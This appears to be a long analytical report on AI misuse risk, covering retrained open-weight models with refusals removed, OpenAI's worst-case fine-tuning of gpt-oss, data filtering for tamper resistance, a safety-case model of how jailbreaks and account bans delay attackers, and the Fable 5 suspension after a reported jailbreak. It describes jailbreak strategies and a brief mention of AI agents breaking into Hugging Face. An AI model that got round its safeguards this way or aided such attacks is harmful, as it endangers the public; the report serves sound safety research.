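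Altering a small model can take minutes, and most people who want an altered model can download one that somebody else has made. In late September 2026 Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, hosted more than 29,000 repositories of models advertised as uncensored or without safeguards. As with jailbreaks, a few skilled people can do the work for everybody else, but the developer can't block an altered model, which keeps working as long as somebody has a copy.

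When CBS News asked about the results, Meta replied that Llama 3.1 undergoes safety evaluations, including simulated attacks, and that its use policy prohibits harmful or illegal uses. The policy would not stop the hypothetical terrorist, who has already decided to ignore it.

The test measured whether the altered models complied with the tester's requests, not whether a person could act on the answers, so it does not establish how dangerous the models are. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models. A small model without refusals may also lack the knowledge to help anyone cause a catastrophe. To find out, the developer has to remove the refusals and measure what the model can do.

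### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it retrained the larger version as a hostile user might and tested the result. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report this test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They criticise the usual practice of reporting how often a model refuses unsafe prompts, because it covers only the version that the developer releases.

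The imagined attacker had technical expertise, strong equipment, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not have built a model of this quality from scratch. On RAND's scale, that budget matches the leading hacking institutions, far above the novices described in most companies' thresholds. It makes sense to assume the stronger attacker even if novices are the main worry, because someone with that much money could retrain the model once and post it for novices to download.

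The team first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, using OpenAI's best methods. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the experts.

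To judge how much this would add to what attackers already had, Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with o3, OpenAI's own closed model. For biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to approximate what an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting up their questions.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests and did worse on the rest. It generally beat the other open models, though often only slightly. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's model. It was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

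The extra training produced little improvement in hacking, and o3 remained ahead. None of the models could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints. Repeated attempts would have helped somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimated the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws on his own machines could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed inside somebody else's network probably could not.

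According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the company's High threshold in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

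The study's main weakness is that a failed attempt to make a model dangerous does not prove that nobody could. Wallace and colleagues had fairly small sets of specialised training data and gave the model simple tools. Most of their tests used harmless tasks that stand in for steps in an attack, and some differences between models were smaller than the random variation. The researchers all worked for the company that wanted to release the model, although SecureBio, an outside organisation, ran some of the tests.

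The study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because the team did not retrain the competing open models, which a determined attacker could make stronger than they appear.

### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Developers can try to build in safeguards that retraining does not remove, a property known as tamper resistance. The record up to 2025 was poor. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could undo existing methods within several hundred training steps, and often far fewer, where each step is a small adjustment to the model's parameters. Two teams had tested TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, and found that it struggled against retraining and made the model's writing less fluent.

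O'Brien and colleagues suspected that these methods failed because developers applied them after the model had learned the dangerous material. Training at that stage tends to hide knowledge without removing it, so a little more training brings it back. O'Brien's team instead tried to keep the model from learning the material at all.

A program searched the training data for terms linked to dangerous biology. In the stricter version, the team discarded every document with two or more of these terms, about one in twelve. In the other version, used for the last stage of training, a second program checked the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training. The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and others on unfiltered data.

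The filtered models performed about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects but much worse on the dangerous topics, scoring no better than chance on one of the two main tests. O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of threat-related biological text, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models protected by earlier methods.

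O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps of retraining is not a large amount in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two processors, and an attacker who can manage a hundred steps can probably manage several thousand more with little extra effort. The researchers think good data may be harder to obtain. The texts they used came from a project that had spent more than $200,000 on its data and tests, and genuinely dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. That supports the Frontier Model Forum's point that removing such data hinders novices much more than experts.

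Filtering also leaves several routes open:

- When a question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it. They lacked the knowledge but could still read. O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker who can find the passage gains little from the model anyway, which is true of simple facts but less so if he needs help to understand them.
- Circuit Breakers, the training method that failed against adaptive attackers in Nasr and colleagues' tests, kept the models from using such passages. But when the team combined retraining with a supplied passage, every defence failed, including filtering and Circuit Breakers together.
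- Filtering does not reliably prevent harmful tendencies such as writing abuse or trying to comply with a dangerous request. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small number of documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency almost anywhere.

The experiment used small text-only models that were not competitive with others of their size, and tested them with multiple-choice questions about facts. It is therefore uncertain how well the method would work on a leading model. Hacking would probably be harder to filter than biology, because much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

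Other attempts had worse results. O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching their models false information about biological threats and found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. In some cases the models' scores on dangerous topics rose. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of certain biological data in gpt-oss's training, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect when they compared it with a similar model trained without that reduction. The remaining half may well have been enough for the model to learn from.

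The leading open models of 2026 have offered little resistance to misuse. AISI's testers wrote in July that refusal training is often easy to reverse and that no current approach guarantees safety. They also tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to The Decoder, the model's safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive hacking. An attacker would therefore have had no refusals to remove for those tasks.

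### How far open models trail closed ones

A closed model's safeguards keep a dangerous ability from attackers only until an open model has it too, so the time between the two releases roughly measures how long those safeguards matter. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives dated estimates of this gap for overall ability and for hacking on its page *Open-weight models*, and AISI has its own estimates for hacking.

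| Estimate | What it covers | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The two hacking estimates don't show that the gap widened after July, because the institutes used different tests on different models. AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, while Epoch AI's October figure is for its successor, GLM-5.3. AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and that it matched a model nearly seven months older on long simulated attacks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. CAISI agreed with AISI's four-month figure for GLM-5.2's hacking but judged its overall ability equal to that of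 GPT-5.2, which was six months older. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives an average across several models, which can easily differ from the result for one.

All of these figures count from the release dates of closed models. A company may use a stronger model privately for months before selling access, so open models are probably further behind the most advanced systems in existence. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

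AISI also found that open models were much cheaper to use. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' listed prices, though DeepSeek's model got less far. An attacker could make about seventy attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude, and so may not need the better model.

The most dangerous abilities may take longer to spread. Two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. If the lag of six to seven months held, an open model would match the April models in October or November 2026. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether this will happen, and they do not cover biology.

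### Whether to publish the weights

A developer who is deciding whether to publish can estimate the marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm if the model is published − expected harm from the models already available

If a similar open model already exists, withholding a new one would prevent almost no misuse. OpenAI relied partly on this argument for gpt-oss, and a later section describes companies that compare what a jailbroken model reveals with what weaker models can already do. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but a series of releases can produce the risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum warned about. If every developer publishes only models that score at most three points above the best open model, ten releases could raise the best open score by 30 points without anyone breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider absolute risk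 as well.

Open models have considerable benefits. AISI's testers list several: users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work, pay only for the computing and rely on a version that no company can withdraw. Some safety research also requires the weights, and O'Brien and colleagues released their models so that others could study what filtering does. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, argues in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* that restrictions would damage innovation and liberty more than the models damage security. These are reasons to accept some risk of misuse, whether or not the refusals survive.

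Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the company in July 2026, The Next Web reports in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't change its defences that fast.

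Evidence from Epoch AI supports Papadatos. In October 2026 its researchers reported that GLM-5.3 could turn public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack. A browser maker can shorten the time between publishing a fix and updating its users, but the owner of an old water pump controller may take months to install a fix, if the manufacturer issues one at all.

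Companies on both sides of the public argument have commercial interests in it. In September Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, published a report calling GLM-5.3 a major cyber risk because anyone can download and modify it. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models, and his company sells the chips that people need to run them. These interests don't make either company wrong, but measurements by AISI or Epoch AI are a better guide than either company's position.

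A developer also can't recall the copies of a model after publishing it. That is a reason to wait when the tests are as noisy as OpenAI's were, or when an ability is new and defenders have not had time to prepare, but it is a weaker reason if a rival is about to publish something similar. The developer could also offer the model through its own servers for some months first and watch how people try to misuse it, although, as Anthropic's reports showed, it would see only the misuse it managed to detect.

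Governments have limited means of delaying the publication of model weights. The strongest open models that AISI and CAISI tested come from China, so an American rule about publishing weights would not bind their developers. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models does not cover open ones. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

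Once a model is published, the remaining protection comes from measures outside it, such as screening DNA orders and repairing vulnerable software. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach OpenAI's High threshold if progress continues, and they call for investment in making society more resilient to biological and cyber threats. By AISI's figures, defenders have about four to seven months to prepare for a new cyber ability after a closed model first shows it.

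## A safety case that estimates how much effort would stop an attacker

Until an open model catches up, safeguards are the main thing that keeps a closed model's most dangerous abilities from the public, and the developer must decide how strong they need to be. In 2025 AISI published an example safety case that shows how to decide this with numbers. It wrote the case with people from Redwood Research (an AI safety organisation), MATS (a research training programme) and MIT. A hypothetical developer measures how long its safeguards delay an attacker, then estimates how much harm attackers would still cause in a year despite that delay. It keeps the model on sale only while the estimate stays below a threshold.

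### The attacker and the argument

The attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The argument does not cover experts or states.

The safety case depends on three claims by the developer: that this is the only way the assistant could push the risk above the threshold, that the safeguards and the procedures for repairing them keep the risk below the threshold, and that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as people can use the model. If any of these is false, the safety case no longer supports its conclusion.

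The safety case relies partly on a judgement that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. That is reasonable for novices, who can't break into a company's servers, but a more capable thief could steal the weights and post them online. The safety case also excludes tampering with the training data to make the model behave worse after release than in tests, on the grounds that nobody able to do this would plausibly want to help novices make pathogens. Both judgements may well be right, but they are claims about what outsiders want, and a real developer would need evidence about particular groups to support them.

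### Measuring the attacker's costs

The developer begins by listing the requests an attacker would need to make at each stage of the work. Because a red team shouldn't end up with instructions for a weapon, the developer may substitute less dangerous requests, provided its safeguards refuse them just as firmly. It doesn't show the list to the people who build the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the safeguards to those requests.

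Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer the requests. Some are contractors with a record of beating safeguards, who earn a wage and a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate. Others enter a public competition and earn money only for the answers they get. The contractors should own no shares in the company, because a shareholder might want the model to pass.

The red-teamers may reword a request, split it into parts, use other AI models, or look for jailbreaks on the internet and on black markets. They can also take the requests in any order, whereas an attacker has to follow the order of the project. A grader tells them whether each answer is good enough, and they can try again five minutes later. A real novice gets no such feedback and may lose weeks to a wrong answer. The red team's results should therefore understate how long an attacker would take. Those results form a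 curve showing how much time the safeguards have added by the first answer, the tenth and so on.

The developer tests account bans separately because, according to AISI, evaluating every safeguard at once is often impractical. A red team measures how much time it loses to bans, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods the red team can't try, such as using stolen identities. The adjustment may need to be large, because a novice who couldn't run the thousands of accounts that Anthropic accused Alibaba of using might be able to buy an account from somebody who runs many.

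### From lost time to expected harm

The safety case calls its calculation an uplift model. It uses the following quantities, with time measured here in weeks:

- a is the number of attempts in a year.
- D is the expected damage from a successful attempt.
- T is the time an attacker spends on an attempt. It varies, and f(t) describes how likely each length t is.
- p_none(t) is the chance that an attacker succeeds after spending time t without an AI assistant.
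- p_pre(t) is the same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards.
- p_post(t) is the same chance with an assistant that has them.
- Q is the number of requests a week that an attacker would make to the unguarded assistant.
- r is the number of requests answered so far.
- E(r) is the total time an attacker has spent getting round the safeguards by the time he has r answers.

Experts estimate a, D, f and p_none. They use tests of the model's abilities to estimate p_pre and Q, and the red team supplies E(r). That leaves p_post, which follows from one rule:

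p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker with an unguarded assistant needs r/Q weeks to make r requests and do the work that goes with them. An attacker who faces safeguards needs the same time plus E(r). The rule gives both attackers the same chance of success once they have the same r answers. In this model, the safeguards delay the answers but don't make them worse.

The yearly risk is the chance of success, averaged over attempts of every length and multiplied by the number of attempts and the damage from each success:

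- R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt
- R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt
- uplift = R_post − R_none

At least one copy of the safety case has p_pre in the formula for R_none, where the definitions require p_none. Using the formula as printed would compare the guarded assistant with the unguarded one, so the uplift could never be more than zero, however weak the safeguards were.

### An example with numbers

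In an example with invented figures, ten people a year each spend 20 weeks on an attempt. Each week of work adds 0.0001 to the chance of success without AI, and 0.001 with an assistant that has no safeguards. Each person using the assistant makes ten requests a week.

If every request needs a new jailbreak that takes 0.4 weeks to find, one answer costs the attacker half a week, made up of 0.1 weeks of ordinary work and 0.4 weeks of evasion. He gets 40 answers in 20 weeks. With an unguarded assistant he would have had 40 answers after four weeks, so his chance of success is 4 × 0.001, or 0.004. If he instead finds a universal jailbreak after one week, he has 19 weeks left, gets 190 answers and has a chance of 0.019. Multiplying by ten attempts gives the yearly figures:

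| Situation | Answers per attempt | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 0 | 0.02 |
| Unguarded assistant | 200 | 0.20 |
| New jailbreak for each request, 0.4 weeks each | 40 | 0.04 |
| One universal jailbreak, found in a week | 190 | 0.19 |

The unguarded assistant adds 0.18 expected successes a year. Safeguards that take the attacker 0.4 weeks to get past on each request remove 89 per cent of that addition, while safeguards that fall to a universal jailbreak after a week remove about 6 per cent. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compares a universal jailbreak to a reusable key. Reuse explains the large difference in the table, because the attacker does the work of finding the jailbreak once and spreads it over all his requests. To protect as well as the per-request safeguards, the others would have to withstand the search for a universal jailbreak for 16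 of the 20 weeks.

Measured progress looks less impressive in these terms. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) similarly reports that his team at the institute took about ten minutes to break the first model and more than seven hours to break the second. Seven hours is less than a fifth of a working week, so if every novice in the example found a universal jailbreak that quickly, the expected successes would fall only from 0.200 to 0.198.

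Novices are slower, and some would never find a jailbreak. Davies calls the time his team needs "a pretty rough metric", and his testers are far better at finding jailbreaks than the attacker in the safety case. The calculation depends on how long a novice takes to find a working jailbreak or get one that somebody else found.

Account bans can still help after the refusals have failed. Suppose the attacker with the universal jailbreak loses his account after every ten answers and needs half a week to open another. He then gets about 127 answers instead of 190, and the expected successes fall from 0.19 to 0.13. If he can buy a new account in an hour, the expected successes return to almost 0.19.

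The rule also underestimates risk when safeguards are very strong. In the example, each answer saves the attacker 0.9 weeks. If evading the safeguards took longer than that per answer, the formula would give a risk below 0.02, which is the risk with no assistant at all (R_none). This is because it assumes that the attacker keeps trying to evade the safeguards even when he would do better using a library. A careful developer would therefore never estimate the risk as lower than R_none.

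### Which assumptions presume restraint

The safety case lists six assumptions behind the uplift model. According to the safety case, some are false, but the developer can make all of them conservative by choosing figures that overstate the risk.

Two of the assumptions in the safety case are more about the work than the attacker's determination. The first is that no attacker succeeds in less than two weeks. The second is that no attacker benefits from more than a fixed number of requests a day, which the experts in the safety case put at three. Both are plausible for laboratory work, because experiments take days however quickly the assistant answers. They would be wrong for hacking, where a model can do much of the work itself. The operators behind the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, had use for thousands of requests.

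**The attacker makes the same requests, in the same order, as he would to an unguarded assistant.** This assumes that he won't change his plan when safeguards slow him down. In the example, ten requests cut ten weeks of work to one. Suppose one of those requests accounts for eight of the nine weeks saved. If he makes only that request, he spends 0.4 weeks on evasion and two on the work, finishing in 2.4 weeks instead of the five he would need if he made all ten. The expected successes rise from 0.04 to 0.083. Letting the red team choose its requests only partly addresses this, because red-teamers look for the easiest requests, while an attacker would look for the most useful. He could also put the remaining questions to a weaker model, as Brown and colleagues' simulated attacker did.

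In the uplift model, the assistant affects the risk only by making an attempt faster or slower. This leaves out money, which can raise or lower the risk. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search would cost more than $14,200 for each kind of threat on the best-defended models, about half of the novice's budget, but he might be able to buy a finished jailbreak cheaply. The model also keeps the number of attempts fixed, although more people might try if weapons were easier to make. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that an AI that coaches people through the work doubles the share of people without a biology doctorate who would try in a given year.

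The safety case also assumes that attackers spend the same amount of time on an attempt whether or not the safeguards slow them down. An attacker in the example who needs an extra 0.4 weeks per request to evade the safeguards, but keeps going for 100 weeks, gets 200 answers and has the same chance of success as someone who used an unguarded assistant for 20 weeks. The safeguards have delayed him by 80 weeks, which may give the police or the developer time to catch him, but the safety case assumes he would have given up long before then.

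How much this matters depends on the shape of the success curve. If an attempt has almost no chance until the attacker has finished most of the work, nearly all the risk comes from the few patient attackers. The developer would then need to know how long the most persistent attackers keep trying. There is little evidence about this because, as Righetti notes, attacks with biological weapons have been very rare.

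**The safety case assumes that each attempt is independent of the others.** Links between attempts would not by themselves change the average number of successes, because averages add up whether or not the events are connected. But attackers who share jailbreaks make it easier for one another to evade the safeguards. If one of the ten people in the example spends 16 weeks finding a universal jailbreak and then posts it, the other nine can use it without doing that work. The safety case partly covers this by letting the red team search for and buy jailbreaks, but the team can't buy jailbreaks that a private group doesn't share.

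**Attempts are spread evenly through the year.** An attacker who has found a jailbreak may prefer to wait for a better model. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* works out when that pays. If Δ is the number of months the attacker waits, h is the jailbreak's half-life (the time after which it has an even chance of still working) and τ is the time AI abilities take to double, then the value of waiting, compared with using the jailbreak today, is

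2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The first factor shrinks as developers patch jailbreaks, and the second grows as models improve. The value is highest at a delay of Δ = h/ln 2 − τ, or with no delay if that is negative. The essay takes τ to be about 4.3 months, based on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Waiting therefore raises the attacker's expected gain whenever the half-life h is longer than about three months. With a half-life of a year, the best delay is 13 months, which nearly doubles the expected gain.

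Like the uplift model, this is a toy model, and it assumes that misuse becomes more valuable at a steady rate. It fits a well-funded group that manages a stock of jailbreaks, as intelligence services do with software flaws, much better than it fits a novice with a grudge. But if such groups exist, a developer can learn little about its safeguards from a quiet first year, and the attacks it has seen are weaker than the ones to come.

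### When the safeguards suddenly fail

A safeguard that holds on the day of release may fail later, when many more people can look for ways round it and share what they find. The safety case therefore commits the developer to three procedures:

- It tests the model and its safeguards before release.
- It keeps testing the safeguards while the model is on sale, with red-teamers who may spend months on a single search.
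- When a test predicts that the risk will exceed the threshold, it improves the safeguards or restricts access within one month.

To check that a month is soon enough, the researchers simulated a worst case. In the simulation, novices began their attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak made the safeguards useless. Those who were partway through kept their progress and continued at the speed of someone with an unguarded assistant. In the run they published, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who acted within a month would have been in time.

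The delay comes from counting an attempt as a success or a failure only when it ends. Attempts that end soon after the jailbreak appears have hardly benefited from it. In the earlier example, with 0.4 weeks of evasion per request, an attempt that ends w weeks after the jailbreak has had 20 − w slow weeks and w fast ones, so the expected number of successes per year is 0.04 + 0.008w. This reaches 0.20 after 20 weeks. If the developer had set its threshold at 0.10, the risk would cross it after seven and a half weeks. If the developer needed a month to respond, it would have about three weeks to discover the jailbreak in time.

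Closing the gap quickly limits the damage considerably. If the developer in the example does so after a month, the lapse adds about 0.013 expected successes, a third of what the working safeguards allow in a year.

The method fails for harms that happen quickly. If an attack takes three days, everyone who starts when the jailbreak appears will finish long before the month is up. The safety case treats fast harms as an open question. The method is also hard to apply where a few requests are enough, or where there are too many routes to harm for any list of test requests to cover. The waterworks technician, for example, needs perhaps a dozen answers and could get them in an evening with a working jailbreak.

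The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when. A group that had been saving a jailbreak for a new model would break that assumption, since it could start several attempts at once.

A developer also can't begin a month-long response until it knows about the jailbreak, and the news may not reach it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. For weapons-related jailbreaks, both companies required researchers to be accepted into a rewards programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability-reporting programmes.

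In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given guidance on making a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The two also suspect that companies have a legal motive for ignoring reports, because a record of known risks could help someone who later sues them, though this motive is harder to establish than the lack of a response.

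Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to collect reports of jailbreaks, pass them to every affected company and publish how long each company takes to fix them. Without such figures, outsiders couldn't check a company's promise to respond within a month. Both work for organisations that study jailbreaks, so they would benefit from better access, but that doesn't make the figures less important. The next section examines a real response to a reported jailbreak, the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch.

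### Estimates of the risk itself

The researchers call the safety case's uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, but warn that combining cautious choices could make it "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. AI companies have published parts of such a safety case. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a commentary on their biological safeguards, judged that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given decent evidence of robustness, but not a full, valid safety case.

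To complete such a safety case, a developer would need figures for the number of attempts and their chance of success. Righetti estimates these for one danger, an epidemic that a lone person or very small group starts deliberately. His model has six parameters: how many people of each type there are, what share could make a virus in a laboratory, what share would be caught or stopped, what share would try in a year, how likely an attack is to cause an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill.

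Righetti puts the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15 per cent a year without further help from AI. If AI enables another tenth of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and produces attack plans that a panel of experts finds satisfactory, the chance rises to 1.0 per cent and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) reviewed the model and gave lower median estimates of 0.1 and 0.6 per cent.

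With AI help, Righetti's range runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent, so the top is nearly ninety times the bottom. A developer could still use the uplift model to compare two sets of safeguards, because the number of attempts and the damage per success multiply both results equally and cancel out. But it couldn't be nearly as confident that either result was below a fixed threshold, which the safety case has to show.

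Experts who forecast the effect of safeguards have been fairly optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk for 2028 at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and kept the weights private, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

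Those measures remove about nine tenths of the added risk, roughly what the example's safeguards achieve when every request needs a new jailbreak. But the survey asked the specialists to suppose that the measures were in place, so it is evidence of how much they think working safeguards would help, not of whether real ones would resist a shared universal jailbreak. The 0.4 per cent figure covers DNA screening and model safeguards combined, so it doesn't by itself show how much each would reduce the risk. The specialists had also misjudged the pace of AI. Most expected models to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 already did so by April 2025.

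The risk of an epidemic doesn't rise in proportion to laboratory skill either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a trial that compared people doing laboratory work with and without AI help. They thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. The other steps of an attack would still stop many people who had mastered the laboratory work, so a developer who estimated p_pre from a laboratory trial alone would overstate what its model adds.

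*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* offers a more general model that covers hacking as well as biology. For each route to harm, it multiplies the expected number of attacks a year by their chance of success and the harm from each success, then subtracts the harm that would happen without AI. Unlike the uplift model, it allows AI to change any of the three figures. It then multiplies the result by an "exposure scalar" that depends on how the company releases the AI. The scalar is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, less than 1 for access limited to vetted users, and possibly more than 1 for open weights.

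That multiplier depends on what AISI's red team is meant to find out, because a universal jailbreak could change it overnight. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* says that its evidence is weakest on this point and that its figures are illustrative. For hacking, it starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). For biology, it finds the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold.

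There is better data on hacking, but hacking can cause harm in more ways. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who breaks into networks and sells the access. One break-in can lead to many different harms depending on the buyer, and tracing them would require chaining several models together. The paper also ties each step of an attack to a single benchmark, although a step may depend on several abilities.

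None of these models explains why an attacker would spend 20 weeks on an attempt rather than two or 200. Economists would expect that to depend on what he stands to gain. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* describes people and groups weighing the value of an AI capability to them against the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more of them decide to acquire it, until enforcement may no longer keep up. Measures that raise the cost therefore protect only for a limited time. In the uplift model's terms, a more useful assistant can increase the time an attacker is willing to spend.

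A barrier that depends on consent can have a place in such a calculation if the analyst credits it only with the people it puts off. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) does this for the refusals on open-weight models, which a skilled user can remove. Its model gives those refusals no effect on determined attackers. They deter a share δ of opportunistic misuse, m, and they also get in the way of people who use the model for defence. If everything else is equal, refusals are worth including when

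δ × m > β × f × d

where d is how much the model helps defenders, f is the friction that refusals cause them, and β is the weight given to that loss. A developer could satisfy this condition and still have done nothing about the attacker who spends 20 weeks on the problem.

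## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the scales for rating jailbreaks that followed

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with the strongest safeguards the company had applied. Anthropic considers the underlying model better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people, so the public's access to those skills depended on how well the safeguards worked. Three days later the American government restricted both models because it feared that hostile users could bypass the safeguards.

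### From release to suspension

Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what followed, mostly from unnamed sources. On Thursday evening, 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about its report. At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. An official said the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call on Friday to take both models down within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat.

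The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The letter used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

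An order based on nationality would have been a weak barrier by itself. Anthropic could have asked users to declare their nationality, but a foreign spy would have lied, and an American criminal could have answered truthfully and kept access. The complete shutdown worked regardless of what users claimed, but it also cut off every honest user of a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

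On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, which Fortune (2026) puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after what CyberScoop describes as weeks of negotiation, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### What the parties said and what outsiders confirmed

The administration justified the order on national security grounds, saying that hostile actors might jailbreak the models. Anthropic says the letter gave no specifics. An official told Axios anonymously that other companies' models were not a threat because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration first. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the suspension would never have happened if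 the company had fixed the problem or paused access itself.

According to AiNews, Ars Technica reported that officials were worried about a jailbreak that could bypass safeguards for chemistry and biology as well as hacking. Such a jailbreak would be much broader than anything Anthropic has described, so the officials and the company may have disagreed about the facts as well as how to judge them.

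Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, described a narrow jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic had seen it used to find a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published 18 days later, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

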